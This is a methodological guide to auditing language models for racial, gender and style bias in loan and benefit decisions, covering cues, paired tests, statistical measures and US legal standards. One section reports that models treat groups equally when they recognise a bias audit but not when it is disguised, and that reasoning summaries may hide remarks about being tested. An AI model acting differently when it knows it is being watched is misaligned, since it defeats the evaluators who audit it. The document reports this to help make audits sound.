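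A careful tester uses the live prompt for the main result and a few variants to see how much that result depends on the wording. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, did this with 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders, and found that models rated women and minority applicants moderately higher. The pattern persisted in GPT-3.5 when they reworded the prompt, removed a step that asked for a summary, or told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidance. They also replaced the school district with a mostly white one in West Virginia, in case the model's knowledge of the real district was affecting its ratings. Few later audits check as much, although the models tested here are now old.

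Real files never come in sets that differ in only one respect. This was a reason Lukk (2026) wrote the 75 templates in *FairFund-Bench* by hand, as requests for financial help, after studying 1.3 million real GoFundMe campaigns. Templates give more control, but they leave out the odd details that make real cases hard to judge.

If every test application is strong and the model approves 99% of them, approval rates can barely differ between groups. Adding borderline cases solves this, but the tester then has to weight the results to match the real mix of applications before estimating how many applicants a gap affects.

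Whether a model judges applications one at a time or side by side can change the bias a test finds. When Lukk's 14 models rated requests one at a time, they favoured Black claimants over white ones by 0.09 points on a five-point scale, and Hispanic and Asian claimants by slightly less. When the same models ranked requests side by side, they placed Asian claimants 0.07 of a position below white ones. Both effects are tiny, but they point in opposite directions. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) compared the two formats for tweets in standard English and in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), and found more bias when the model rated the two versions together. A lender that decides applications one at a time should therefore test its model that way.

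### What each cue changes

| Cue | What a changed decision shows | What else the cue may change | How easily a model could recognise the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated race or sex | The model responds to the category | Little, though such statements are rare in real files | Very easily |
| Name | The model responds to the name | Apparent social class and age | Easily if near-identical files appear together |
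| Neighbourhood | The model responds to the address | Property values, local incomes, policing | With difficulty |
| Dialect or writing style | The model responds to how the text is written | Apparent education, formality, reading level, sometimes the facts | With difficulty |

Names are a useful cue because they appear in nearly every real file. Any one name also suggests a social class and a generation, so a tester should use many names for each group. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, took the 50 first names most strongly associated with each group from each of three lists. The lists hardly overlapped, but the models' responses to them had a correlation of about 0.99, so the choice of list seems to matter little, at least for the most distinctive names.

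A tester can check whether a model connects a name with a race by asking it to identify the person's race. When Gaebler and colleagues did this, the model's answer in most cases matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. Tonneau and colleagues found much lower rates. Given a typically Black first name, Meta's Llama 3.1 identified the user as Black at most 11% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so between 9% and 36% of the time, depending on the list of names. The set-ups probably explain the difference. Gaebler and colleagues changed the name and pronouns throughout an application, while Tonneau and colleagues supplied only a first name and allowed the answer "unknown".

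A cue can change a model's answers even if the model does not identify the user's group from it. OLMo 2, a fully open model, never identified a user as Black from a question written in AAVE, but its answers changed more with dialect than those of the other two models tested.

Neighbourhood is the hardest cue to use in mortgage tests, because changing the address also changes the property market. The tester can look for pairs of areas with similar house prices and incomes but different racial make-up, though such pairs may be scarce and atypical. The problem is smaller for car loans, because local house prices have little to do with the loan. Neither of the two large comparisons of cues published in 2026 included neighbourhood, so nobody knows whether it would give the same results as the other cues.

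Dialect changes the request itself, so it introduces the most confounders. Tonneau and colleagues had a model translate prompts into AAVE and a native speaker review the results. The translations had a lower reading level than the originals. Across all the prompts in the study, reading level predicted the answers for every combination of task and model, so part of an apparent dialect gap could be due to simpler sentences. The comparison text was standard English, which people of every race write.

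Naming a user's group or dialect is a different cue from writing the prompt in dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) tests the two cues separately, with some prompts stating that the user is Black, White or Singaporean and others implying it through dialect. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found more bias when a prompt described someone as a dialect speaker than when the person's text was in dialect. Earlier studies of explicit labels for other groups had found the reverse.

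### Different cues can reverse the result

Tonneau and colleagues put 14.8 million prompts to three models, asking for health, salary and legal advice in cases where race and gender should make no difference. They signalled race with an explicit statement, a first name, African American Vernacular English or an earlier conversation. In eight of the nine audits (one for each model and task), at least one cue showed a gap in favour of Black users while another showed a gap against them, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. Cues for gender also conflicted in this way in eight of nine audits. An auditor who used only one cue would have found a gap in the opposite direction from most cues in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender.

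Many of the gaps were small. OLMo 2 had the largest dialect gaps, with results for AAVE prompts only 4% to 8% above or below those for standard English. With so many prompts, even a 1% gap can be statistically significant, so the eight reversals are less dramatic than they sound. They are still a good reason not to treat any single cue as a stand-in for race.

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, found the same problem with seven models and six cues. For each cue, they compared results by age, gender and race on eight tasks, making 24 comparisons. Twenty showed a significant difference when users stated their group in their own message, nine when the cue was past conversations written by real people, and only one when it was a name in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the conversation). The direction of the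 difference also varied by cue. Conversation histories often gave Black users higher results than white users, while explicit statements did the opposite on two tasks.

Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model treats an explicit statement as a request to tailor the answer. This is plausible for advice, and it would mean that results from prompts stating a borrower's race poorly predict how a chatbot treats borrowers who never mention theirs. Both studies concern the person asking for advice, so they apply to decisions about loan files only by analogy. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), which measured bias in decisions about individuals, also found that most models showed less net bias with names than with explicit labels.

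Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the results for each cue separately, with the range, instead of one pooled figure. The credit union should begin with the cues in its own files, which are names, addresses and the style of the letters. A test with stated race is still useful as the cleanest check on whether race itself affects the decision.

### When a model can recognise the test

In one of Lukk's tasks, each model divided $10,000 among people who needed help with rent, medical bills or education. In the transparent version, the requests were identical except for the names. The typical model gave every claimant the same amount in 100% of the sets that varied race. In the disguised version, each claimant also had a different story, and Lukk rotated the names across the stories so the effect of race could still be calculated. The typical model then split the money equally in only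 2% of the race sets and 28% of the gender sets. The average gap between white and other claimants rose from $36 to $121.

Some of that rise is probably noise, because Lukk averages the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, and random variation raises this average once the stories differ. But the drop in equal splits is far too large to be noise.

The models may have split the money equally because they detected an audit, or because the prompts resembled bias tests in their training data. A more charitable explanation is that they followed the principle that two people with identical needs should get identical sums. Whichever explanation is right, the effect was specific to race and gender. When otherwise identical requests differed in why the person needed money, the typical model split equally only 3% of the time.

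A model can recognise a test without acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at noticeably different rates depending on the setting. In *Value Leakage*, a note announcing a test reduced bias. Most models rarely mentioned being tested unless the note was there, but Kimi and Qwen, two Chinese model families, often did so without it. A tester can search the model's written reasoning for such remarks, but companies often release only a summary of that reasoning, which may omit them.

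The simplest precaution is to send each version of a case in a separate request, so that the model never receives two near-identical files together. This also matches how most lenders work, since they assess applications one at a time.

### Separating a group gap from individual instability

Language models sometimes decide the same case differently after changes that should not matter, such as rewording the case or reordering the options. This is called individual instability, and it can look like discrimination when a tester compares only two versions.

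Suppose the credit union tests 1,000 pairs of applications, and 40 pairs receive differing decisions. If 20 of those favour group A and 20 favour group B, the group gap is zero. If 30 favour A and 10 favour B, the gap is two percentage points. Individual instability is 4% in both cases. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired decisions, checks whether the split between the two directions is more uneven than chance would produce. Testers who count every changed decision as bias will report group bias in the first case, where the gap is zero, but those who report only the gap will overlook 40 applicants whose loans depended on something irrelevant.

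Controls help show why decisions change between matched cases. Running the same text twice measures the model's randomness. Reversing the order of the options measures its sensitivity to order. Rewording a letter without changing its style shows how often new wording alone changes the decision. If rewording changes 4% of decisions and rewriting the letter in another dialect also changes 4%, the dialect has not detectably increased the number of changes, though those changes might still favour one group.

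In *Lost in Translation*, Kumar (2026) audited ten models in eight languages, using reworded English questions as a baseline. Average stereotype scores were lower than in English for all 70 combinations of model and non-English language. But Hindi, Korean and Swahili were the only languages where the drop was clearly larger than the change from rewording the English questions.

A finding of no difference needs another kind of control, because it could mean that the model treats everyone alike, that it ignores the letter completely, or that the tester's software failed to insert the names. Kumar documents three common programming errors that erase signs of bias without warning. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) measures small models' bias together with their competence, to catch the kind of "vacuous neutrality" that the base models showed on BBQ.

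A positive control is a change that should alter the result. For example, the credit union could double an applicant's debts and confirm that approvals fall. If they don't, the test can't support a finding that names make no difference. But a large change like this shows only that the test can detect large effects. To show that it can detect a gap of one or two points, the tester needs enough cases, and can also plant a gap of known size in the data, as Kumar did.

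### A worked case: remedies for financial complaints

Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, combined all of these controls in one audit. The cases were real complaints from the CFPB's public database. Three AI systems assigned each complaint one of three remedies: no action, a correction without payment, or money. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each returned a single answer, while Jev returned a probability for each remedy.

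Priest used writing style as the cue and had two models each rewrite every complaint in 36 styles, one for each combination of two ages, three kinds of place (urban, suburban and rural), two levels of education and three levels of socioeconomic status. Priest told the models to preserve every fact. After exploring the data on 2,000 complaints, Priest ran the main test once on 1,000 new ones, which produced 72,000 rewritten texts.

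Complaints written in styles associated with older, college-educated and better-off people received slightly more generous remedies, while the type of place had no detectable effect. The largest gap in the share of complaints awarded money was GPT-4o-mini's education gap of 0.47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.83). Complaints in the high-school style received money about 95% as often as those in the college style.

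The instability was larger:

| System | Versions awarded money | Pairs of styles with different monetary decisions | Complaints with mixed results across the 36 styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 6.3% | 22.9% |
| Jev | set to match each GPT model | 2.6–3.3% | 10.0–12.6% |

The 3.8% figure understates how much style matters for complaints that win money, because most complaints get no money in any style. In half of the differing pairs, or 1.9% of all pairs, the first version wins money and the second does not. Dividing 1.9% by the 8.6% of versions that win money gives about 22%. So a complaint that wins money from GPT-4o-mini would lose it about one time in five if it were written in another of the 36 styles. The same calculation gives about 28% for GPT-5-mini.

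For Jev, the controls suggest that style is mostly not to blame for this. Priest measured how much of the probability moved from one remedy to another, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scoring the same text twice moved 0.021 on average, and reversing the options moved 0.058. Two rewrites of a complaint in the same style, one by each rewriting model, differed by 0.091, almost as much as two rewrites in different styles, which differed by 0.092.

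In a further analysis, style effects that appeared in both models' rewrites accounted for only 1.6% of the variation within a complaint. The choice of rewriting model accounted for 47%, and option order and random noise for 12%. Most of the remaining 39% is probably wording, though it could include style effects that appeared in only one model's rewrites. Priest did not repeat this breakdown for the GPT models. However, GPT-4o-mini chose a different remedy for about 3% of identical texts when Priest reran them a few days later, so some of its instability is also unrelated to style.

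For the positive controls, GPT-4o-mini edited 200 complaints to add a documented bank error or to make the problem the customer's own fault. Adding the error raised GPT-4o-mini's average remedy by more than one step. The difference in remedy between the strengthened and weakened complaints was 49 times the largest style gap for GPT-4o-mini, 75 times for Jev and 387 times for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini's ratio is so high mainly because its style gaps were tiny, and it responded less to the added bank error than GPT-4o-mini did.

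Rewriting a complaint can accidentally change its facts, and a changed fact would justify a different remedy. Priest had two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, compare rewrites with their originals for 40 complaints. Claude flagged a change that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of rewrites, and GPT-5.2 in 11.7%. Both caught nearly all of the deliberate edits, but they seldom agreed on which ordinary rewrites had problems. Among the rewrites that neither flagged, GPT-4o-mini's instability was 94% of its level in the full set, so changed facts explain little of it. Human reviewers would make this check stronger.

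GPT-4o-mini's education gap was much larger where Jev could identify the intended style than where it could not. Yet when Priest asked GPT-4o-mini to guess who had written the complaints, it labelled 96% of them "young" and 92% "college". Like OLMo 2 with dialect, it responded to the writing without identifying the writer's group. The gaps were linked mainly to the complaints' vocabulary, grammar and politeness rather than to their content, so rewriting every complaint in one standard style is an obvious remedy to try.

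Priest registered predictions in a dated public record before running each test, and 9 of the 12 predictions about the direction of gaps between groups were correct. The gap sizes and instability rates in the table came from later analysis, and Priest labels them that way. The record also includes a planned extension to 4,000 complaints that Priest dropped. Disclosures like these let readers judge whether the analyst searched for a convenient result.

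The audit's writing styles come from a model's portrayal of how groups write, not from samples of real people's writing, and they did not cover race, gender or dialect. The prompt also stated that only about 3% of complaints lead to payment, which may have lowered the awards. When Priest pooled all 3,000 complaints, GPT-4o-mini's socioeconomic gap was 0.84 points, and the data did not rule out a gap above one point.

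### Can race change while everything else stays fixed?

Some philosophers and legal scholars think that matched pairs rest on a mistake. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) starts with Berkeley's graduate admissions in the 1970s, when the school admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap disappeared within departments because women more often applied to the competitive ones. The usual analysis treats sex as a trait that influences the choice of department, and then estimates the effect of sex with the department held fixed.

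Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that sex is a social category and many of its supposed effects are part of what the category means, so holding them fixed removes part of what is being studied. The same argument applies to race in a loan file, because schools, jobs and neighbourhoods are part of what it means to be Black in America. A file with the name "Jamal" that is otherwise typical of a white applicant does not describe the same person with a different race, and it may describe hardly anyone.

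One reply is that the test concerns perception. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) interprets random names on job applications as changing one aspect of race, how others perceive it. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, think the same problem arises for perception, because perceived race is bound up with perceived schooling and much else. Another reply, from the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow, is that race is a "bundle of sticks", any of which a researcher can change separately.

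Mossé and colleagues build on that idea with a comparison to colour. Nobody can change an object from red to blue without also changing its exact shade. But if a bird pecks at every shade of red and no shade of blue, we can still say that redness causes the pecking. Race, as a summary of many more specific features, can be a cause in the same way if different ways of changing it have similar effects. For example, changing "Greg" to "Jamal" would have to affect decisions in much the same way as changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university.

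Comparisons of cues suggest that this condition often does not hold for current language models. If names and dialect shift the same model's outputs in opposite directions, there may be no single effect of race to measure. A tester can avoid this problem by describing the measured effect as one of names rather than of race.

Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues that an effect of race can be defined without holding everything else equal. In the main example, a prosecutor reads a file that includes the place of arrest. One comparison puts both a Black and a white suspect in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. Another puts the Black suspect in Brownsville and the white suspect on the wealthy, mostly white Upper East Side, because those places are more typical of each group. Leavitt argues that both comparisons measure causal effects, and that the researcher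 has to choose between them and defend the choice.

Whether a test holds neighborhood fixed can decide its result. Suppose a model recommends charges in 50% of Brownsville cases and 30% of Upper East Side cases, whatever the suspect's race, and that 80% of Black suspects and 20% of white suspects come from Brownsville, with the rest from the Upper East Side. Race has no effect when the test compares suspects from the same neighborhood. But if neighborhood varies with race, as it does in life, the model recommends charges for 46% of Black suspects and 34% of white suspects, a gap of 12 points. Leavitt found a similar difference in real data from an experiment on Hispanic voters, who showed no preference for Hispanic candidates under the first comparison and a clear preference under the second.

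In the earlier identity, the first comparison measures the cue effect, and the second measures the cue effect plus the file effect. The second comparison is close to an outcome test if the files match the real pool. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) adapts a similar idea to individual complaints by changing related features along with the protected one. The weakness is that some of those features may be legitimate reasons for a decision. A lender would reasonably say that lower income is a reason to lend less, even if income varies by race.

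American courts mostly ask the narrower question. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court said its Title VII test is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". But the justices disagreed about what to hold fixed. The employer had fired a man who was attracted to men. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired.

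## Measuring the gap between groups

Suppose a mortgage lender uses a language model to decide 1,000 applications from each of two groups, and the model approves 620 from group A and 480 from group B. The simplest measure is the difference in approval rates, which is 14 percentage points. The adverse impact ratio divides group B's rate by group A's, which gives 0.48 ÷ 0.62 = 0.774.

If a large landlord's model accepts 98% of group A and 95% of group B, the adverse impact ratio is 0.97, which is close to parity. The same model refuses group B 2.5 times as often as group A (5% versus 2%).

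In the formulas below, pA and pB are the two groups' approval rates.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers | Mortgage lender | Landlord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in rates | pA − pB | How many more approvals does group A get per 100 applicants? | 14 points | 3 points |
| Adverse impact ratio | pB ÷ pA | How does B's chance of approval compare with A's? | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Denial ratio | (1 − pB) ÷ (1 − pA) | How much more often does the model refuse B? | 1.37 | 2.50 |
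| Odds ratio | [pB ÷ (1 − pB)] ÷ [pA ÷ (1 − pA)] | How do B's odds of approval compare with A's? | 0.57 | 0.39 |

The lender looks worse than the landlord on the adverse impact ratio but better on the odds ratio. The difference in rates is the best guide to how many people a gap affects, which is 140 per 1,000 applicants for the lender and 30 for the landlord. The odds ratio has the technical advantage that counting refusals instead of approvals only inverts it. Logistic regression, the usual method for adjusting yes-or-no decisions, also reports its results as odds ratios. But people often misread them. Group B is 77% as likely to get a loan, not 57% as the lender's odds ratio of 0.57 might suggest. A tester should choose the main measure before seeing the results and publish the raw counts so that readers can calculate the others.

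The ratio also depends on which group's rate is the denominator. US employment guidance uses the highest rate of any group, whereas the version common in machine learning uses the majority group's rate. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object that using the majority group assumes it is always the best treated. Using the highest rate causes a problem with small groups, because a group of five applicants who all got loans would set a standard of 100%.

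The choice of applicant pool can matter even more. Suppose the lender's chatbot had discouraged 226 of group B's weakest candidates from applying, all of whom the model would have refused. Group B would then have 480 approvals from 774 applications, or 62%, and the measured gap would disappear even though no more loans had been approved.

A lender with several branches should add up their counts before calculating a gap, because an average of the branches' gaps can be badly wrong. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) shows this with one set of online comments divided among 20 simulated auditors. When the groups were unevenly spread, many auditors found a gap in the opposite direction from the true one, but adding up the counts gave the right answer.

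### Could the gap be chance?

A model that treats both groups alike will still approve slightly different shares of each, depending on who happens to apply. A significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. For two separate groups of applicants, with nA and nB people and an overall approval rate p, the usual statistic is:

z = (pA − pB) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/nA + 1/nB)]

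A z above 1.96 or below -1.96 is conventionally considered significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance would produce such a result less than one time in 20. The mortgage lender's z is 6.3, and the landlord's would be 3.7 if it also had 1,000 applicants from each group.

A confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of gaps that fit the data. For the lender, the 95% interval runs from 9.7 to 18.3 percentage points for the difference and from 0.71 to 0.84 for the ratio. So the lender can be practically certain that a gap exists, but not that the underlying ratio is below 0.80.

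If the lender had instead received 50 applications from each group and approved 31 and 24, the approval rates and their ratio would be the same, but z would be only 1.4. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in six. A significant gap is probably real, but it can still be small. With 100,000 applicants in each group, approval rates of 62.0% and 61.4% would be significantly different, although their ratio would be 0.99.

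### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule flags an adverse impact ratio below 0.80. It goes back to a California advisory panel in the early 1970s. Four federal bodies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department, adopted it for hiring in their Uniform Guidelines of 1978. The rule gave agencies with small staffs a quick way to decide which employers to examine more closely.

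People often quote the rule without its exceptions. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the result is not statistically significant. The lender with 50 applicants per group could therefore fail the rule without a finding of adverse impact, and the landlord with a ratio of 0.97 could be found to have caused adverse impact despite passing.

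The EEOC called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb", according to *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025). Watkins and colleagues argue that a ratio below 0.80 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact. Courts give more weight to significance tests, and showing a statistical gap is only the first of the three legal steps.

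Judges disagree about how large a statistically significant gap must be to count as disparate impact. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), Black police officers challenged a hair drug test that nearly all Black and white officers passed, so the ratio of pass rates was close to 1, as in the landlord's case. The federal appeals court for the First Circuit accepted the statistically significant difference without also requiring "practical significance". This approach protects groups from small but real disadvantages, but an institution with enough applicants will almost always have a statistically significant gap.

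Software tools often present the 0.80 threshold as more authoritative than it is in law. Watkins and colleagues examined seven tools for checking AI systems and found that six suggested 0.80 as a cut-off. One called it "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Microsoft's Fairlearn was the exception, but they report that a data scientist who could not find a threshold there looked one up in IBM's tool and used 0.80.

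The ratio is the most common regulatory measure in lending, according to *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* by Coots, Bartlett and colleagues. The 0.80 cut-off, however, has no special legal status for a loan or a tenancy.

The cut-off may soon lose its official status in employment too. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. Like the CFPB on lending, the department fears that liability for effects alone pushes employers towards decisions based on race. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC has since asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw the guidelines. The government's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, according to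 the National Law Review, but none appears to have been issued by early December.

Significance tests would keep some legal value even under the Justice Department's view, because its Office of Legal Counsel accepts statistics as one kind of evidence that an employer discriminated on purpose.

### Analysing a matched-pair test

In a matched-pair test, each case appears in both groups of decisions. Suppose the credit union from the previous section runs 1,000 pairs of car loan applications that differ only in the applicant's name. The model denies only the version with a typical minority name in 60 pairs, and only the other version in 20. Both versions get the same decision in the remaining 920 pairs.

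The gap is (60 − 20) ÷ 1,000, or 4 percentage points. If names had no effect, the 80 differing pairs would split roughly evenly, about 40 each way. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

(60 − 20)² ÷ (60 + 20) = 1,600 ÷ 80 = 20

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and a value of 20 or more would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tests. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 2.3 to 5.7 points.

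The 920 matching pairs do not enter the statistic, which makes the test so sensitive. Suppose the model denied both versions in 100 of them, making the overall denial rates 16% and 12%. A tester who ignored the pairing and compared these rates as if they came from 2,000 unrelated people would get 6.6 on the same scale instead of 20. The evidence would look much weaker because ordinary differences between applicants would add noise that the pairing removes.

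McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. If a tester rewrites 100 applications in ten ways each, the sample is still closer to 100 independent cases than to 1,000, because a borderline application tends to stay borderline in every version. Priest therefore resampled whole complaints, with all 36 versions of each, when calculating confidence intervals. When only a couple of dozen pairs differ, an exact test based on coin-toss probabilities is safer than the formula above.

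### How many cases are enough?

A small test can easily miss a real gap. Before starting, a tester should decide on the smallest gap worth finding and calculate how many cases are needed to find it. The usual targets are a 5% significance level and 80% power, which means the test would detect a gap of the chosen size four times in five.

Suppose the true denial rates are 10% and 12%. For an outcome test with equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

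n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88] ÷ (0.12 − 0.10)² ≈ 3,800

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a small gap requires a large sample. Detecting a difference between 10% and 11% takes about 14,700 people per group.

Pairing greatly reduces the sample size needed. If a name change alters 4% of decisions, 3% in one direction and 1% in the other, about 780 pairs are enough to detect the same 2-point gap. Group gaps are harder to detect when individual decisions are less stable. If the name change alters 8% of decisions, 5% one way and 3% the other, the tester needs about 1,570 pairs.

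The same arithmetic limits what small published tests can detect. The study by Bhargava and colleagues had 99 housing scenarios. With 99 pairs and 10% of decisions changing, the gap would have to be about nine points for a tester to detect it 80% of the time. A tester would miss a six-point gap about half the time.

A non-significant result does not show that the groups fare equally, because the test may have been too small. To test for equivalence, the tester picks the largest acceptable gap and checks whether the data rule out a larger one. Priest used equivalence tests to show that every adverse impact ratio in the main audit was above 0.80, but acknowledges choosing the limits after seeing the main results. When Priest pooled all the complaints, the ratio for socioeconomic status was 0.917, which passed the equivalence test at a limit of 0.80 but not at a stricter limit of 0.90. The choice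 of limit can change the result, so it belongs in the tester's preregistered plan.

### Testing many groups at once

A tester who compares several racial groups, both sexes and a few age bands across different loan types soon has 20 comparisons. If the model treats everyone alike and the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

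The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With a significance level of 5% and 20 comparisons, a result counts as significant only if its p-value (the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real gap) is 0.0025 or lower. This keeps the risk of one or more false alarms at or below 5%, but it misses many real gaps.

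The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict than Bonferroni's correction, since it limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps the tester reports. Suppose five comparisons have p-values of 0.004, 0.013, 0.027, 0.20 and 0.60. The tester ranks them from smallest to largest and calculates a limit for each by multiplying its rank by 0.01, the 5% level divided by five. The first three p-values fall below their limits of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, so the tester reports those three gaps. Bonferroni's correction would keep only the first.

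Priest applied the Benjamini–Hochberg method to the predictions about which writing styles would do better. That method seems the better choice for an internal screen, where a false alarm leads only to a second look, while Bonferroni makes more sense for a public accusation. Neither method works if the tester runs 20 comparisons and reports only five.

### When the groups differ in risk

A raw ratio can suggest discrimination where a lender is only responding to risk. Suppose the mortgage lender's model places applicants in two bands according to their credit scores, and approves 80% of the low-risk band and 30% of the high-risk band, whatever their group:

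| | Low-risk applicants approved | High-risk applicants approved | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 512 of 640 (80%) | 108 of 360 (30%) | 620 of 1,000 |
| Group B | 288 of 360 (80%) | 192 of 640 (30%) | 480 of 1,000 |

The totals are the same as before, but the 14-point gap disappears within each band. For this reason, Coots and colleagues think adverse impact ratios have limited value as evidence. Economists have usually responded by using a regression to compare applicants with similar incomes, debts and credit histories.

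But the adjustment can also conceal discrimination. Suppose the credit score leaves out rent payments, and 280 of group B's 640 "high-risk" applicants have paid their rent reliably for years and are as safe as the low-risk band. With accurate scores, group B would have 640 low-risk applicants, the same as group A, and would get 620 approvals, so the faulty score accounts for the entire gap. Yet the table stays the same, and the adjusted comparison still shows no difference between the groups, because it adjusts for the faulty score.

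Approval data cannot distinguish these two situations, but repayment data can help. If 5% of truly low-risk borrowers default and 20% of truly high-risk ones do, then in the second situation about 13% of group B borrowers labeled "high-risk" will default, compared with 20% of group A borrowers with the same label.

Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, give names to both mistakes. Omitted-variable bias comes from leaving out something that legitimately affects the decision. Included-variable bias comes from adjusting for something that should not affect it, or not by as much as it does. They propose a three-step method:

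1. Estimate each person's risk from all the available information, using what later happened to similar people.
2. Compare the decisions for people from different groups with the same estimated risk, adjusting for that estimate and nothing else.
3. Calculate how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to influence the results to change the conclusion.

The second step helps in the case of the landlord who rejects anyone with a six-month break in their rental history. An ordinary regression that includes the break finds no difference between groups, because the break explains every rejection. The method of Jung and colleagues instead compares people who are equally likely to pay, so the gap reappears if breaks barely predict missed rent. They applied the method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City and found that traditional tests could give misleading results.

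The method's accuracy depends on its estimate of risk. A lender knows whether approved borrowers repaid, but not whether refused applicants would have. Outcome records can also be biased, for example if they count arrests instead of crimes. An outside auditor rarely has all the information the lender used, which Coots and colleagues note can include thousands of variables.

The choice of adjustments is also a legal question. In Coots and colleagues' reading, courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a justification for gaps in loan outcomes. They cite a 2008 mortgage case in which a court rejected the argument that "market forces" explained higher prices for Black borrowers. The Justice Department's opinion takes the opposite approach in employment, where it would require plaintiffs to prove that the employer's own practice, not an outside factor, caused the gap.

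A tester can avoid much of this dispute by reporting the raw gap first and then showing how each adjustment changes it. If the gap disappears only after adjusting for a particular input, the next step is to check whether that input predicts the outcome equally well for both groups.

### Who was wrongly refused?

Approval rates say nothing about whether the right people got approved. For that, a tester can look only at applicants who were truly eligible and compare how often the model approved them:

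P(approved, given eligible and in A) − P(approved, given eligible and in B)

The measure researchers call equality of opportunity compares how often a model wrongly refuses eligible people in each group. Suppose group A has 600 eligible benefit claimants and the model approves 570 of them, while group B has 450 and the model approves 405. The model wrongly refuses 5% of eligible people in group A and 10% in group B. A full check would also compare how often it approves ineligible people in each group.

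Biswas and colleagues point out that the measure requires the tester to know the right answer for each case. A benefits office can find out by having experienced staff decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the model's answer. A lender can find out for people it refused only by lending to a few of them as an experiment.

A risk score is calibrated across groups if it means the same thing for each group. If a model gives 100 people in group A and 100 in group B a 10% risk of default, about ten of the 100 in each group should default. A language model that only answers "approve" or "deny" gives no score to check, so the tester has to request a probability or use another output that depends on the score, such as the interest rate.

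Coots and colleagues found that, among borrowers with the same interest rate at a large online lender, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women slightly less often than men. The lender had withheld its risk score, so the researchers also built their own model from the same inputs. Without race or gender as inputs, the model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of women.

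Comparing default rates across all approved borrowers would not have worked as well. Suppose a lender with perfect estimates approves everyone whose risk of default is below 10%. If half of group A's approved borrowers have a 2% risk and half have an 8% risk, while all of group B's have an 8% risk, then 5% of group A's approved borrowers and 8% of group B's will default. The lender applied the same rule to everyone but seems to have been more generous to group B. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality, because the average borrower's risk is a poor guide to the risk of a borrower at the cut-off.

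In their main test, Coots and colleagues compared the lender's profits from each group. If a lender matches interest rates to risk accurately, loans to each group should earn about the same return, even if some groups are riskier. On 79,251 three-year loans from 2019, the lender earned 7.7% a year from Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% from white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 8.3% from men and 9.1% from women. Black borrowers and men therefore paid slightly low interest rates for their risk, and women paid slightly high ones.

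The lender's profit targets don't seem to explain the unequal returns. A lender that wants extra profit for taking extra risk could produce unequal returns without any error, but this lender's targets were among the highest for Black borrowers and men, which would produce the opposite result. A serious limitation of the test is that a lender could pass it by refusing minority applicants at random and charging the rest a fair rate. The researchers also had to infer race and gender from names and addresses.

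### Equal outcomes and equal accuracy can conflict

When groups differ in their average risk, one model usually can't satisfy all of these measures. Suppose a score has two values, "high" and "low". In both groups, 80% of the people who score high repay, and 20% of those who score low do. The score is perfectly calibrated. In group A, 750 of 1,000 people score high, and in group B, 500 of 1,000 do. The lender approves everyone with a high score.

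| | Approved | Would repay | Would repay but refused |
|---|---|---|---|
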